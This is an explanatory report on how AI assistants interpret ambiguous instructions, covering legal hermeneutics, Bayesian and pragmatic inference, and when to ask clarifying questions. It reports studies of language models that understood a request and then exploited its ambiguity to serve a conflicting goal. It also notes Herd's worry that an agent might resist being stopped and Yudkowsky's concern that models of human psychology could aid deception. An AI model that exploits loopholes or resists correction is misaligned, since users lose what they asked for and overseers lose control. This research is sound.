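# How an AI assistant should resolve ambiguous instructions

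## What an instruction leaves open

An AI assistant is a program that acts on requests in ordinary language, for example to answer a question, write code, book a flight or order groceries. People leave most of what they want unsaid, much as they would with a friend or colleague, and the assistant has to supply the rest before it can act. When assistants could do little more than answer questions and play music, a wrong guess was an annoyance. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan attribute the greater stakes now to the harness, the ordinary code around a language model that gives it a browser, a command line or a payment system and lets it work without checking back. In their example, an agent whose user wants coffee might order a cup for delivery in three weeks or buy a coffee plantation, either of which an onlooker would recognise as "getting coffee".

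An instruction is underspecified when several different actions would satisfy it as worded, but the user would not accept them all equally. Suppose a user at home tells an assistant "get me some apples", and the assistant can place orders, spend the user's money and direct a household robot. It could have the robot pick apples from the tree in the garden, or it could buy them at a nearby corner shop or at the supermarket where the user normally buys food. Each of these is a reading, one specific way of taking the instruction, and each would get the user apples. But the user would probably not be equally pleased with all three. The garden apples are free but may be sour, the corner shop is quick, and the supermarket has the variety the user eats every week.

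### Three kinds of gap

The request for apples is ambiguous partly because "get" can mean either picking or buying, which involve different tools and costs. A dictionary does not help much. David Chapman, in Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, mentions that the Oxford English Dictionary has 645 definitions of "run", and argues that these are ways of using the word in different contexts, without clear borders between them. The assistant needs to know whether to pick or buy the apples, regardless of whether these count as two senses of "get" or two ways of getting.

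Suppose the user had typed "buy me some apples" instead. No word in that sentence is ambiguous enough to cause trouble, but the sentence leaves out the shop, the time, the variety and the number of apples. The assistant must settle all of these unstated details to complete the purchase, whether or not it notices that it is making a choice.

Limits are the easiest gap to overlook. The user did not set a maximum price or forbid taking apples from the neighbour's tree, and it would have been odd to do so. An assistant has to choose a shop to buy apples, but it can easily finish the errand without considering who owns a tree. An assistant that plans competently will therefore notice missing details as it works, but may never notice missing limits.

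Schneier and Raghavan make a related distinction between two kinds of failure. They name the first after Dionysus, who granted King Midas his golden touch exactly as requested. The agent takes the words literally and delivers something the user never meant, such as a new phone number for someone who wanted fewer spam calls. They name the second after the golem of Prague, a clay guardian that went to unreasonable lengths to protect its community. The agent achieves what the user meant but causes collateral damage, for example by posing as millions of buyers in an online queue to get a concert ticket. They add that a single errand can fail in both ways, as when an assistant asked for apples returns with inedible crab apples taken from next door.

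### Why obedience takes interpretation

In the design known as "do what I say", the assistant aims to carry out its instructions, not to pursue the user's wider good. This narrows the assistant's job, but it still has to interpret the instructions, for reasons lawyers worked out long before computers existed.

The jurist Francis Lieber wanted firm rules for reading constitutions and statutes. His *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (second edition, 1839) begins with a household example, in which a housekeeper hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things that the servant has to infer. One is that the money is for the meat and is not a present. Three are details of the errand. He should go at once, or when his other work is done, or the next day if the order comes in the evening. He should buy the cuts that this household commonly uses for soup,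 and he should go to the family's usual butcher or some convenient stall, not one needlessly far away. The other four are limits: he should get the best meat he can for a fair price, return the change, add nothing disagreeable or injurious to the meat, and fetch it for the family's use and not his own.

Much of what determines a request's meaning lies outside its words. The coins in the servant's hand make it clear that "fetch" means buy. In the apples case, a shopping budget sent with the request would have all but ruled out the garden tree.

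Lieber thought the housekeeper could not have spelled everything out, because each of the eight specifications would need specifications of its own. The housekeeper would have to say what a fair price is compared with, and how far away is needlessly far. He attributed this to the nature of communication. Minds have no direct access to one another and must use signs, and outside mathematics no set of signs rules out every misunderstanding. He recalled nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to speak with absolute clearness that he never manages to ask for food. Lawmakers had made the same mistake, he believed, by adding explanation to explanation until the statutes became more obscure.

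William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, gave an example in a footnote. In 1838 a boiler explosion on a Thames steamer killed a fireman named Andrew Brown. The coroner's jury recorded the explosion in detail, down to the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of burning cinders. The court still found the record invalid. It gave no time for the explosion, and although it said Brown died "instantly", the judges held that this could mean the following day.

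Lieber concluded that a speaker must rely at some point on the listener's "common sense and good faith", which are separate requirements. A servant who lacks good faith can know which meat the family wants and still buy the cheapest, and a well-meaning servant can buy the wrong cut for lack of common sense.

The soupmeat order later became a standard exercise in American textbooks on reading statutes. *Fetch Some Soupmeat* (Eskridge, 1995) observed that the order seems straightforward because the housekeeper and the servant share their assumptions, and because those assumptions remain true while he carries it out. The first condition fails if the servant is new and does not know the family's butcher, and the second fails if the butcher's shop is shut. An AI assistant faces the first problem when it has no record of where the user shops, and the second when the supermarket has run out.

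In their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores describe someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. The person looks, sees none, asks where it is, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The first answer was true but useless. In a passage reproduced on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page, Winograd and Flores explain that a serious question comes from a background of understanding and purpose, and that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to that background.

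Chapman's essay keeps the wording the same and changes the purpose. In a biochemistry laboratory, where the person asking wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would spoil, mentioning the eggplant is a helpful warning. For two people dying of thirst in a desert, an eggplant in an abandoned refrigerator may be very good news. Choosing between a chemical sense and a drinking sense of "water" is not enough to settle what the listener should say. Chapman shows this with a listener who says yes because there is some weak lemonade. Whether that is a good answer depends on how thirsty the other person is and what they like to drink, and neither is part of the meaning of "water".

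A do-what-I-say assistant also cannot avoid interpretation by falling back on the literal meaning of its instructions. An assistant that sends the robot to the garden because the tree is closest has interpreted the request just as much as one that orders from the supermarket. It has applied a rule, "least distance", that the user never gave it. Lieber rejected the phrase "literal interpretation" as inadmissible.

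John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew a different lesson from the eggplant example and defended the formal, logic-based tradition that Winograd and Flores attacked. In a note on their book, McCarthy (1986) conceded that some of their examples, including the refrigerator question, which he liked, made trouble for the formal systems AI had used until then. He thought the solution was more elaborate non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, and perhaps a formal theory of context. Chapman holds that there is no general method, only improvisation with whatever the situation offers. They disagree about how a machine could interpret a request, but neither view supports the idea that it could do without interpreting.

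### Words, intent, preference and good

If the assistant has to look past the words of an instruction, it matters which of at least three things it looks for. Discussions of AI often treat these as one thing, "what the user wants".

The words of the request for apples fit all three readings. The user's intent is what they meant to have done by making the request. Here that might be buying a bag of the usual variety from the supermarket, though some critics doubt that the user had a definite intention at all. The user's preferences also cover options they don't know about. For example, the garden apples may have ripened early this year. The user hasn't looked, but would like them better than anything in a shop. After a week indoors, what would be good for the user might be a walk to the shop, in which case the assistant would serve them best by declining the errand.

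An assistant could aim at any of these. If it aims at intent, it orders from the supermarket and may mention the tree. If it aims at preference, it sends the robot into the garden. If it aims at the user's good, it suggests a walk. In this report, "intent" always has the narrow sense, and the do-what-I-say design can work only if it recovers intent in that sense.

An assistant can try to do what its operator wants and still get it wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, allows for this by defining an aligned assistant as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes to the store to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when in fact the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned, using a distinction from the philosophy of language between *de dicto* and *de re* readings. The assistant is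 trying to do "whatever the operator wants" under that description (*de dicto*), even though the operator doesn't want the particular thing it is trying to do, which is to buy apples (*de re*). On Christiano's account, knowing more about the operator would make the assistant better but not more aligned.

Christiano's example differs from the running one because the operator never asked for apples; the assistant was acting on a belief about the operator's tastes. Once a user has asked for apples, a general preference for oranges is not enough to justify bringing oranges, because people often ask for things they like less, such as when they are baking or expecting guests. Christiano considers "what the operator wants" the murkiest part of his definition and regards clarifying it as part of the problem still to solve.

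Wei Dai, a frequent critic of this division, objects that it makes some problems sound less urgent than he believes they are. If alignment covers only the motive, then helping people understand their own values, or defend those values against manipulation, counts as mere competence. His objection has some force when applied to interpreting requests, because a user who receives the wrong fruit has the same problem whatever the assistant's motives were. But the remedy depends on the motive. A well-motivated assistant will correct its mistake once it learns of it, and can use whatever information the user adds. More information won't reform a badly motivated assistant, and may help it cheat.

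There is experimental evidence that language models can fail in the second way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. They found that models could identify the ambiguity and use it to pursue the goal instead of what the user wanted. Similarly, an assistant asked to buy some apples, but with a standing goal of spending as little as possible, might bring in two bruised apples from the lawn on the grounds that two is "some". Exploiting such a loophole takes a fairly good grasp of what the user meant. In Lieber's terms, these models had common sense but lacked good faith, the reverse of Christiano's assistant with its unwanted apples.

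### Do what I mean

The wish for machines that respond to intent has an old name, "Do What I Mean", or DWIM. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, whose operating system had a DWIM command. When she typed it after an error, the machine would try to work out what she had been attempting, and it succeeded surprisingly often.

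Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, later used the phrase for a scale of increasingly ambitious designs, set out in Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*. His subject is an advanced AI that carries out tasks for its users, and his main example is the order to cure a patient's cancer. The apples fit the scale as well:

- With no understanding of human intentions, the AI may propose to remove the cancer in a way that kills the patient, and the user has to veto such plans one by one. The apple-buyer has to veto the neighbour's tree.
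- At "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", the AI has a general notion of what people care about. Its plan for the operation includes sealing the blood vessels it cuts, and the plan for the apples leaves the neighbour's tree alone.
- "Do What You Know I Understood" adds a model of the user's beliefs. The AI reports any difference between what the user expects to happen and what it expects itself, for instance that the apples will arrive tomorrow and not tonight.
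- At "Do What I Know I Mean", the AI has a psychological model that predicts how users behave, and can infer the purpose of a request: the user wants the patient to be healthy, or wants to bake a pie.
- "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" takes the model beyond what the user now thinks. The AI notices that some further fact, such as the ripe apples in the garden, might change the user's mind.
- With extrapolated volition, the AI does what the user would have told it to do if the user were as intelligent as the AI.

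Intent in the narrow sense roughly corresponds to "Do What I Know I Mean". Beyond that level, the AI aims at what the user would prefer with better information, and finally at what an idealised version of the user would order, which the actual user might not recognise. Yudkowsky is wary of this shift. He thinks that when the AI predicts a new fact would change the user's mind, it should normally warn the user, and should act on that prediction only if there is very good reason to trust its model.

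Yudkowsky also lists drawbacks of moving up the scale. A system that draws up its own plans from a rich model of human wishes has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. The danger is smaller if the system uses the model only to flag doubtful plans that come from somewhere else. Accurate models of human psychology would also make it easier for a system that had gone wrong in some other way to deceive its programmers. Finally, users learn to stop checking a system that nearly always guesses correctly. Yudkowsky contrasts a trick that works 99% of the time with one that works 99.999999% of the time, or one failure in a hundred requests with one in a hundred million. At 99%, users may already have stopped checking, and a household that sends a few requests a day would see a failure about once a month.

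Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, proposes keeping the checking. In his design, "do what I mean and check", the assistant carries out the instruction as it was meant and confirms with the user before consequential steps. It studies what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than trying to find out what they want from life and deliver that. Herd compares the assistant to a good employee. Before preparing an unfamiliar report, this employee confirms which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee does not take customers from another product to get them. The employee also asks before clearing the boss's calendar, even when quite certain that the boss wants a holiday. In the apples example, the assistant would take the request to mean the usual supermarket, and would check before doing anything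 costly or hard to undo.

Herd favors building a powerful AI to follow instructions rather than giving it good values and letting it act on them, mainly because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough or keep them stable in a system that goes on learning. If people launch a system that pursues values on its own authority, and those values are slightly wrong, they may have no way to intervene. People can give instructions one at a time, so they can decide what they want next year without first settling what they want for the distant future.

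Herd also expects instruction-following to make mistakes easier to repair. "Stop" and "tell me what you are planning" are both instructions, and an assistant that obeys them is largely corrigible, meaning that it helps the people in charge of it notice and correct its mistakes. Its understanding of those people can then start out imperfect and improve as they work together. This assumes that AI systems improve gradually enough for people to make these corrections, and Herd accepts that the scheme looks much worse if they improve too quickly.

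Another of Herd's reasons is that he expects developers to attempt this design whether or not it is the best one. They already train their models to follow instructions, and the people who run AI projects would like to stay in control of what they build. This is more a reason to study the design than to endorse it, and Herd says that pausing development would probably be wiser.

In later writing, Herd became more doubtful that the design would be easy to get right, though he still thought it easier than instilling values. Training usually rewards a model for completing the latest instruction, and an assistant whose only goal is to complete it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it halfway. Herd suggests a ranked set of standing orders: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.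 It also doesn't address what he sees as the other large problem, that the assistant may understand a foolish or malicious order perfectly and carry it out as meant.

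## Working out which reading is most likely

Herd's assistant has to carry out an instruction as the user meant it, so it needs a way to estimate what the user meant. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs when evidence comes in. Here the evidence is the wording of the request. The probability of a reading given the words is proportional to the probability it had beforehand, times the chance that someone who meant it would use those words:

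P(reading | words) ∝ P(reading) × P(words | reading)

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the likelihood. ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies these terms for each reading, then scales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant starts with a prior of 0.2 that the user wants apples picked in the garden, 0.3 that they want them bought at the corner shop and 0.5 that they want them bought at the supermarket. Suppose too that 30% of people who want apples picked would say "get me some apples" and 70% would say "pick". Among people who want apples bought, 80% would say "get" and 20% would say "buy".

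| Reading | Prior | Chance of saying "get" | Product | Probability after hearing "get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from the garden | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Buy at the corner shop | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Buy at the supermarket | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The products add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 gives the last column. Hearing "get" more than halves the probability of picking, because most people who wanted that would have said "pick". The odds between the two shops stay at three to five, because people say "get" equally often whichever shop they have in mind.

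These figures are made up, and an assistant built on a language model need not do the calculation explicitly. If its priors and likelihoods are right, its guesses should match the answer the rule gives. Even then, it may have considerable doubt. The supermarket is the best guess here, but an assistant that always acted on it would be wrong about three times in seven.

### Where the priors come from

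Much of the prior comes from the user's habits. An assistant with a year of order history can count how often the user bought apples at each shop. With a new user, it has to rely on what people generally do.

In February the tree is bare, so the prior for picking drops to zero and the priors for the two shops rise to 0.375 and 0.625. Whether the user says "get" or "buy" then makes no difference, because neither word favours one shop over the other.

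The user's surroundings can count for more than either. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot to bring a cup. If the speaker is standing at the kitchen sink in rubber gloves, they probably mean a dirty cup from the living room. If they are at the bathroom sink, they probably want a clean one. Some of the evidence may also arrive after the instruction. In one of the paper's test tasks, a person asks for a cup and says they will be in the bathroom, but the house has several. A robot that watches for a few seconds can see which one the person walks towards.

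The assistant can include anything the user attaches to the request as a further likelihood. Suppose half of the people who want apples bought attach a shopping budget, but only 1% of those who want them picked do. Multiplying the products in the table by these likelihoods lowers the probability of picking from about 9% to about 0.2%. This assumes that, among people with the same reading in mind, those who say "get" are just as likely to attach a budget as those who don't. If they are more likely to, the assistant counts part of the same evidence twice.

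Leaving a reading out gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that, since zero times anything is zero. If the user meant the farmers' market and the assistant never considered it, the assistant will divide all the probability among three wrong readings, and one of them may look nearly certain.

### What the user could have said

In the calculation for "get", the evidence against picking came from a word the user didn't use. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people treat conversation as cooperative, so a listener expects a speaker to be relevant and to give about as much information as the purpose requires. The listener can then draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of these words over others that were available. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. For example, a guest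 who reports eating some of the apples implies that some are left, though "some" is literally true of someone who ate them all.

Extra detail in an instruction can be as informative as missing detail. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, describe a person who is tidying a room and could use either a book or a coat. There are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa. The person asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Someone who wanted the coat would have no reason to mention the sofa, because there is no other coat. Mentioning the sofa makes more sense if the person wants one particular book out of many.

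The rational speech acts model, associated with the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, turns this reasoning into arithmetic. The calculation for the apples took the 30% and 80% as given, but this model derives such figures from the meanings of the words and an assumption that speakers choose them sensibly. It has three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener discards the readings that the words don't fit and keeps the priors for the rest. Here "fit" is 1 if the words are true of the reading and 0 if they are not:
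   L₀(reading | words) ∝ fit(words, reading) × P(reading)
2. A speaker with a particular reading in mind favours words that would lead the literal listener to it, minus the effort of saying them. The number α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better wording:
   S₁(words | reading) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(reading | words) − cost(words)])
3. The actual listener applies Bayes' rule, using that speaker for the likelihood:
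   L₁(reading | words) ∝ S₁(words | reading) × P(reading)

Suppose the user can say "get", "pick" or "buy", α is 1, and all three words take equal effort. "Get" fits all three readings, so a literal listener's probabilities stay at 0.2 for the garden, 0.3 for the corner shop and 0.5 for the supermarket. "Pick" would make the listener certain of the garden. "Buy" would rule out the garden, leaving the corner shop at 0.375 and the supermarket at 0.625.

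A speaker who means picking therefore compares a 0.2 chance of being understood from "get" with certainty from "pick", and says "get" one time in six. A speaker who means the supermarket compares 0.5 with 0.625, and says "get" four times in nine because it is nearly as good as "buy". The rate is the same for the corner shop. These rates, 17% and 44%, are lower than the 30% and 80% in the table, but their ratio is also three to eight. Only the ratio affects the result, so the third step gives 0.09, 0.34 and 0.57 again.

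How much the listener reads into an omission depends on α. If α is 2, the assistant assumes that the user chose the words more carefully, and the probability of picking falls to about 0.02. That assumption would be a mistake with someone shouting a request from another room. The result also depends on the list of things the user might have said, which the model needs as an input. If a user never says "pick" about fruit, the assistant learns nothing from its omission. The speaker in the second step also addresses an imaginary literal listener, whereas a real user may choose words with this particular assistant's habits in mind, which needs separate treatment.

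### Evidence from what the user does

People often give an instruction in the middle of doing something. Suppose the user carries a ladder towards the apple tree and calls out "get me some apples". If 40% of people who want apples picked would first carry a ladder towards the tree, and 1% of people who want them bought would, the probability that the user wants them picked rises from 0.09 to 0.79. The evidence from the ladder outweighs both the prior for shopping and the evidence from the choice of verb.

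Inverse planning means working backwards from someone's actions to the goals that would have made those actions sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which finds efficient actions for a given goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to infer goals from words and actions together, in a system called CLIPS.

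CLIPS treats the user as someone who has drawn up a joint plan, with a part for the user and a part for the assistant. The user follows their own part, more or less. The chance of each move falls as its expected cost rises, in proportion to exp(−β × cost), where a larger β means a more efficient user. From time to time the user also speaks. The system models this by picking out a few important steps of the joint plan, forming a command from them, and using a language model to estimate how likely someone would be to phrase that command in the words the user actually said. Bayes' rule then combines the two kinds of evidence:

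P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The second factor covers only the user's actions, even though the joint plan also includes actions for the assistant. If it covered both, an assistant that had been standing still would take its own idleness as a sign that the user's plan needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions from outside the user's plan, and so not as evidence of what the plan contains.

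CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person on a grid tries to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open with a key of the matching colour. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key and there are three. The assistant can work out which key is meant from the gem the person is moving towards and the door in the way. In another, the person asks for one red key but will need two, and CLIPS fetches both. Another 25 problems were set in a simulated household. In one of these, a person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each.

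On the gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only their actions. The corresponding household figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. A perfect score was impossible because some of the problems leave more than one goal open. On average, 97% of the keys and doors CLIPS chose were correct, compared with 65% for the better of two assistants that took the instruction literally. CLIPS's guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with those of 100 human participants.

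The agreement with human judges is good evidence that people combine words and actions in roughly this way. The evidence that CLIPS would be useful in a real kitchen is weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, and they measured how much time the assistant saved using a simulated user that followed the kind of joint plan the system assumes. CLIPS also checks every possible goal in turn. This is easy with four gems, but the researchers acknowledge that it breaks down when there are many possible goals, as there would be in almost any real household.

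Wan and colleagues' method, FISER, trains a neural network to infer the user's intention as a separate step before it plans any action. In their main example, a woman has been putting books into a box one at a time and says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A system that goes straight from words to actions can locate the sofa but has no way to decide what "that" is. FISER's first phase, which they call social reasoning, uses the sentence, the state of the room and the woman's earlier actions to infer the task, "hand her the book on the sofa". The second phase plans the movements. An optional stage first identifies the part of her plan that she wants help with, which here is getting all the books into the box.

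They tested this on HandMeThat, a set of household tasks described in text, with four levels of difficulty. The network, with only about five million parameters, had one attempt at each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Level | Straight to actions | Infers the task first | Also infers the user's plan | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the instruction is clear | 77.7 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 100 |
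| 2: the user's earlier actions settle it | 55.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 80 |
| 3: the choice of words matters too | 36.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 40 |
| 4: the available evidence doesn't settle it | 38.3 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 30 |

Inferring the task first helped at every level. Also inferring the plan helped only with the most ambiguous instructions, and hurt performance when the instruction was already clear. Wan and colleagues suggest that the extra prediction used capacity the small network needed for planning. Inferring the intention first also helped a large general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which completed 25% of the Level 2 tasks with a carefully written prompt and 36% when the prompt also included this step. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

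The trained network did better than people at Levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned from thousands of examples what the simulated people in this benchmark tend to want, and not because it understands human intentions better than humans do. What it learned is a very good prior for HandMeThat but may be a bad one for real homes. The Level 4 results fit this explanation, since only a strong prior can help when the evidence leaves a request ambiguous.

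### When inference overrides the order

An assistant that can infer what the user is after may conclude that the user gave the wrong order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse whether it should then obey. In their model a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to take that action or a different one. The two share the same interests, but only the person knows what those interests are. The robot has to learn them from the orders, which are sometimes mistaken. The person picks each order with a probability proportional to exp(value of the action / β), so a small β describes someone who nearly always orders the best action and a large β someone who orders almost at random. (This β runs the opposite way to the one in CLIPS.)

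Their measure of success is the autonomy advantage, meaning the extra value that the robot expects to obtain over simply following the order:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person, which acts on its average estimate of their preferences, can expect to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys. The order is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects to do better. If the person never makes mistakes, each order is the best action under every set of preferences that the robot still considers possible, so the robot always obeys. If the person does make mistakes, always obeying produces worse results than acting on the estimate, and in the long run the robot follows only the orders that are right. Its advantage over an obedient robot is largest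 with the most erratic people, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are noisier evidence.

All of this depends on the robot's model of the person. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which ten features determined an action's value and the robot's model included more or fewer than ten. With irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still served the person better than a robot that always obeyed. With some of the real features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could leave the person worse off than an always-obedient robot would.

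This could happen with the apples. Suppose the user regularly says "buy apples at the corner shop" because a friend runs it, and the assistant's model covers price, distance and variety but not friendship. The assistant infers from these orders that the user cares a great deal about distance. One day the robot is already outside the supermarket when the order comes. The assistant concludes that the user has forgotten where the robot is, and buys the apples at the supermarket. Each inference was reasonable given the model, but the user wanted to buy from the friend.

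Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard that uses a robot which adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. If its model is correct, such a robot will follow a person's first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Orders that fail this condition should be rare. The robot can therefore obey every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, while checking whether it would have agreed with each order had it heard only that one. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this recovered some of the loss when the model lacked features and did not reduce performance when it had them all. This type of robot also acts correctly if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, unlike the theoretically optimal robot. They conclude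 that for the time being robots should err on the side of obedience.

These results concern what people prefer, not what they mean by an instruction. Each order in the model names an action, so it is never ambiguous, and the robot decides only whether to replace it with something the person would like better. An assistant that aims only at what the user meant has much less freedom to replace an order. If the user typed "100 apples" after months of ordering ten, it could reasonably suspect a slip, because the user probably didn't mean to order a hundred. But it could not buy from the supermarket after the user had named the corner shop and meant it. The lesson about missing features still applies to interpretation. An assistant that can't think why someone would want a reading will tend to rate it as improbable, even when the user meant it.

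### Understanding a request and dodging it

A wrong result does not always mean that the listener misunderstood. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, studied how children exploit the wording of requests they understand. One child, told to do some reading, read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to the other couch. The researchers surveyed 260 parents about 425 children, and the parents reported that 60% of the children did this or used to. The behavior typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight, and faded around nine or ten.

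The survey doesn't show for certain which children had understood. Some parents reported that their children used loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think those children were more likely to be genuinely confused. By five or six, children are much better at working out what other people think and mean. They need this skill to use a loophole, because they have to see what the parent wants, notice that it conflicts with what they want, and find another reading of the words that avoids the conflict.

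A second experiment examined why people use loopholes. Fifty-five adults read short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole, and rated how much trouble the child would be in on a scale from 0 to 3. They rated loopholes 0.65 points lower than refusals and expected parents to find them funnier. In a pilot, 20 children aged four to ten also expected less trouble for a loophole than for a refusal. A loophole lets the child do as they like while keeping the excuse that they misunderstood. However, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found in *Skirting the Sacred* that intentional misunderstanding looks worse when it involves a moral violation.

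Bridgers and colleagues sketch how the rational speech acts model could accommodate this. The listener first works out the intended meaning in the usual way, then predicts what would happen if they complied. If the outcome is bad for the listener, they reconsider the possible readings, weighting them by usefulness as well as probability. An assistant with a standing goal of saving money could calculate the correct figures of 0.09, 0.34 and 0.57 for the apples and still send the robot to the garden, because garden apples are free.

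From the outside, this looks just like an assistant that wrongly believed the user wanted garden apples. Telling them apart requires a separate test of what the assistant thinks the user meant. Choi and colleagues included one in their experiments on language models. In one set-up, the prompt told a model to keep as many of some object as it could while still complying with a user, who then asked for "some". In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked the model whether such a user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models they tested answered all of these questions correctly. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, which had a perfect score, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, sometimes out of a stock of 10,000.

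These models, from 2024 and early 2025, were less sensitive to context than people. People might be expected to give away paper clips more freely than gold rings, but price had no consistent effect on what the models did. According to later work by Bridgers's group, people's use of loopholes also depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. When Choi and colleagues gave models the stories from that work, rank had no consistent effect.

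The prompt gave the models the goal of keeping the objects, so a model that handed over one ring was favouring one instruction over another, which does not show that it was greedy. An assistant in a shop's app could face the same conflict if the shop told it to promote expensive apples and the customer asked for "some nice ones". If it bought the most expensive apples, nobody could tell from the purchase alone whether it had misjudged what the customer wanted or had understood and served the shop instead.

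## Deciding whether to ask

The supermarket is the most likely reading of "get me some apples", with 40 chances in 70, but the best reading to act on also depends on how much each wrong guess would matter. A user who wanted the supermarket may be fairly happy with apples from the corner shop, since they arrive sooner. A user who wanted the corner shop was probably in a hurry, and will mind more if the apples come from the supermarket. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 10.

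| What the assistant does | User wants picking (6/70) | User wants the corner shop (24/70) | User wants the supermarket (40/70) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from the garden | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.69 |
| Buys at the corner shop | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Buys at the supermarket | 0 | 6 | 10 | 7.77 |

The last column is the average score, weighted by probability. For the corner shop this is (6 × 0 + 24 × 10 + 40 × 8) / 70 = 8.00. The assistant should therefore buy at the corner shop, even though the user more likely meant the supermarket. Wrongly choosing the corner shop loses 2 points and wrongly choosing the supermarket loses 4, so the supermarket is the better guess only when it is more than twice as probable, and here it is 1.67 times as probable.

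These scores, like the probabilities, are made up, and a small change in either could reverse the choice. But when two options are this close, the assistant loses little on average by taking the slightly worse one, much less than the 2 points it loses on average by not knowing what the user meant.

### What a question is worth

An assistant that knew the right reading would always score 10, while one that acts without asking can expect 8.00. A full answer to "where should I get them?" is therefore worth 2 points.

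"Should I buy them or pick them?" is worth less. In 6 of the 70 cases the user says "pick" and the assistant scores 10. In the other 64 the user says "buy", and the assistant still has to choose a shop. The corner shop remains the better choice, with an expected value of 8.75. The average is (6 × 10 + 64 × 8.75) / 70 = 8.86, so the question is worth 0.86. All the gain comes from the users who say "pick", because after "buy" the assistant does what it would have done anyway. In February, when the tree is bare, the question is worth nothing because no answer could change what the assistant does.

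Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question in general form:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant finally does, and U(y) is how good that is for the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the best result it can expect if it acts now. The idea predates language models. Pranav M R and colleagues cite Eric Horvitz's design principles for interactive software, which recommend using dialogue to resolve important doubts about a user's goals, while considering the burden of that dialogue.

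One example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer would supply a missing detail, but the table probably matters more if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue.

The same applies to the apples if the user will answer only one yes-or-no question. "Should I buy them?" is worth 0.86, as before. "Do you want them from the supermarket?" is worth 1.14, because a "yes" brings the score to 10, and after a "no", buying from the corner shop has an expected score of 8. Buying apples for someone who wanted them picked is the worst mistake in the table, but it is too rare to be the best one to ask about.

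The assistant should ask a question only if it costs less than it is worth, with both measured in the same units. Suppose the difference between a perfect errand and a useless one, 10 points, is worth £5 to the user. Then the full answer is worth £1, and the answer to "buy or pick?" is worth about 43p. If that difference were worth £500, the same probabilities would make the full answer worth £100. This supports Seth Herd's proposal to check before consequential steps but not before every step.

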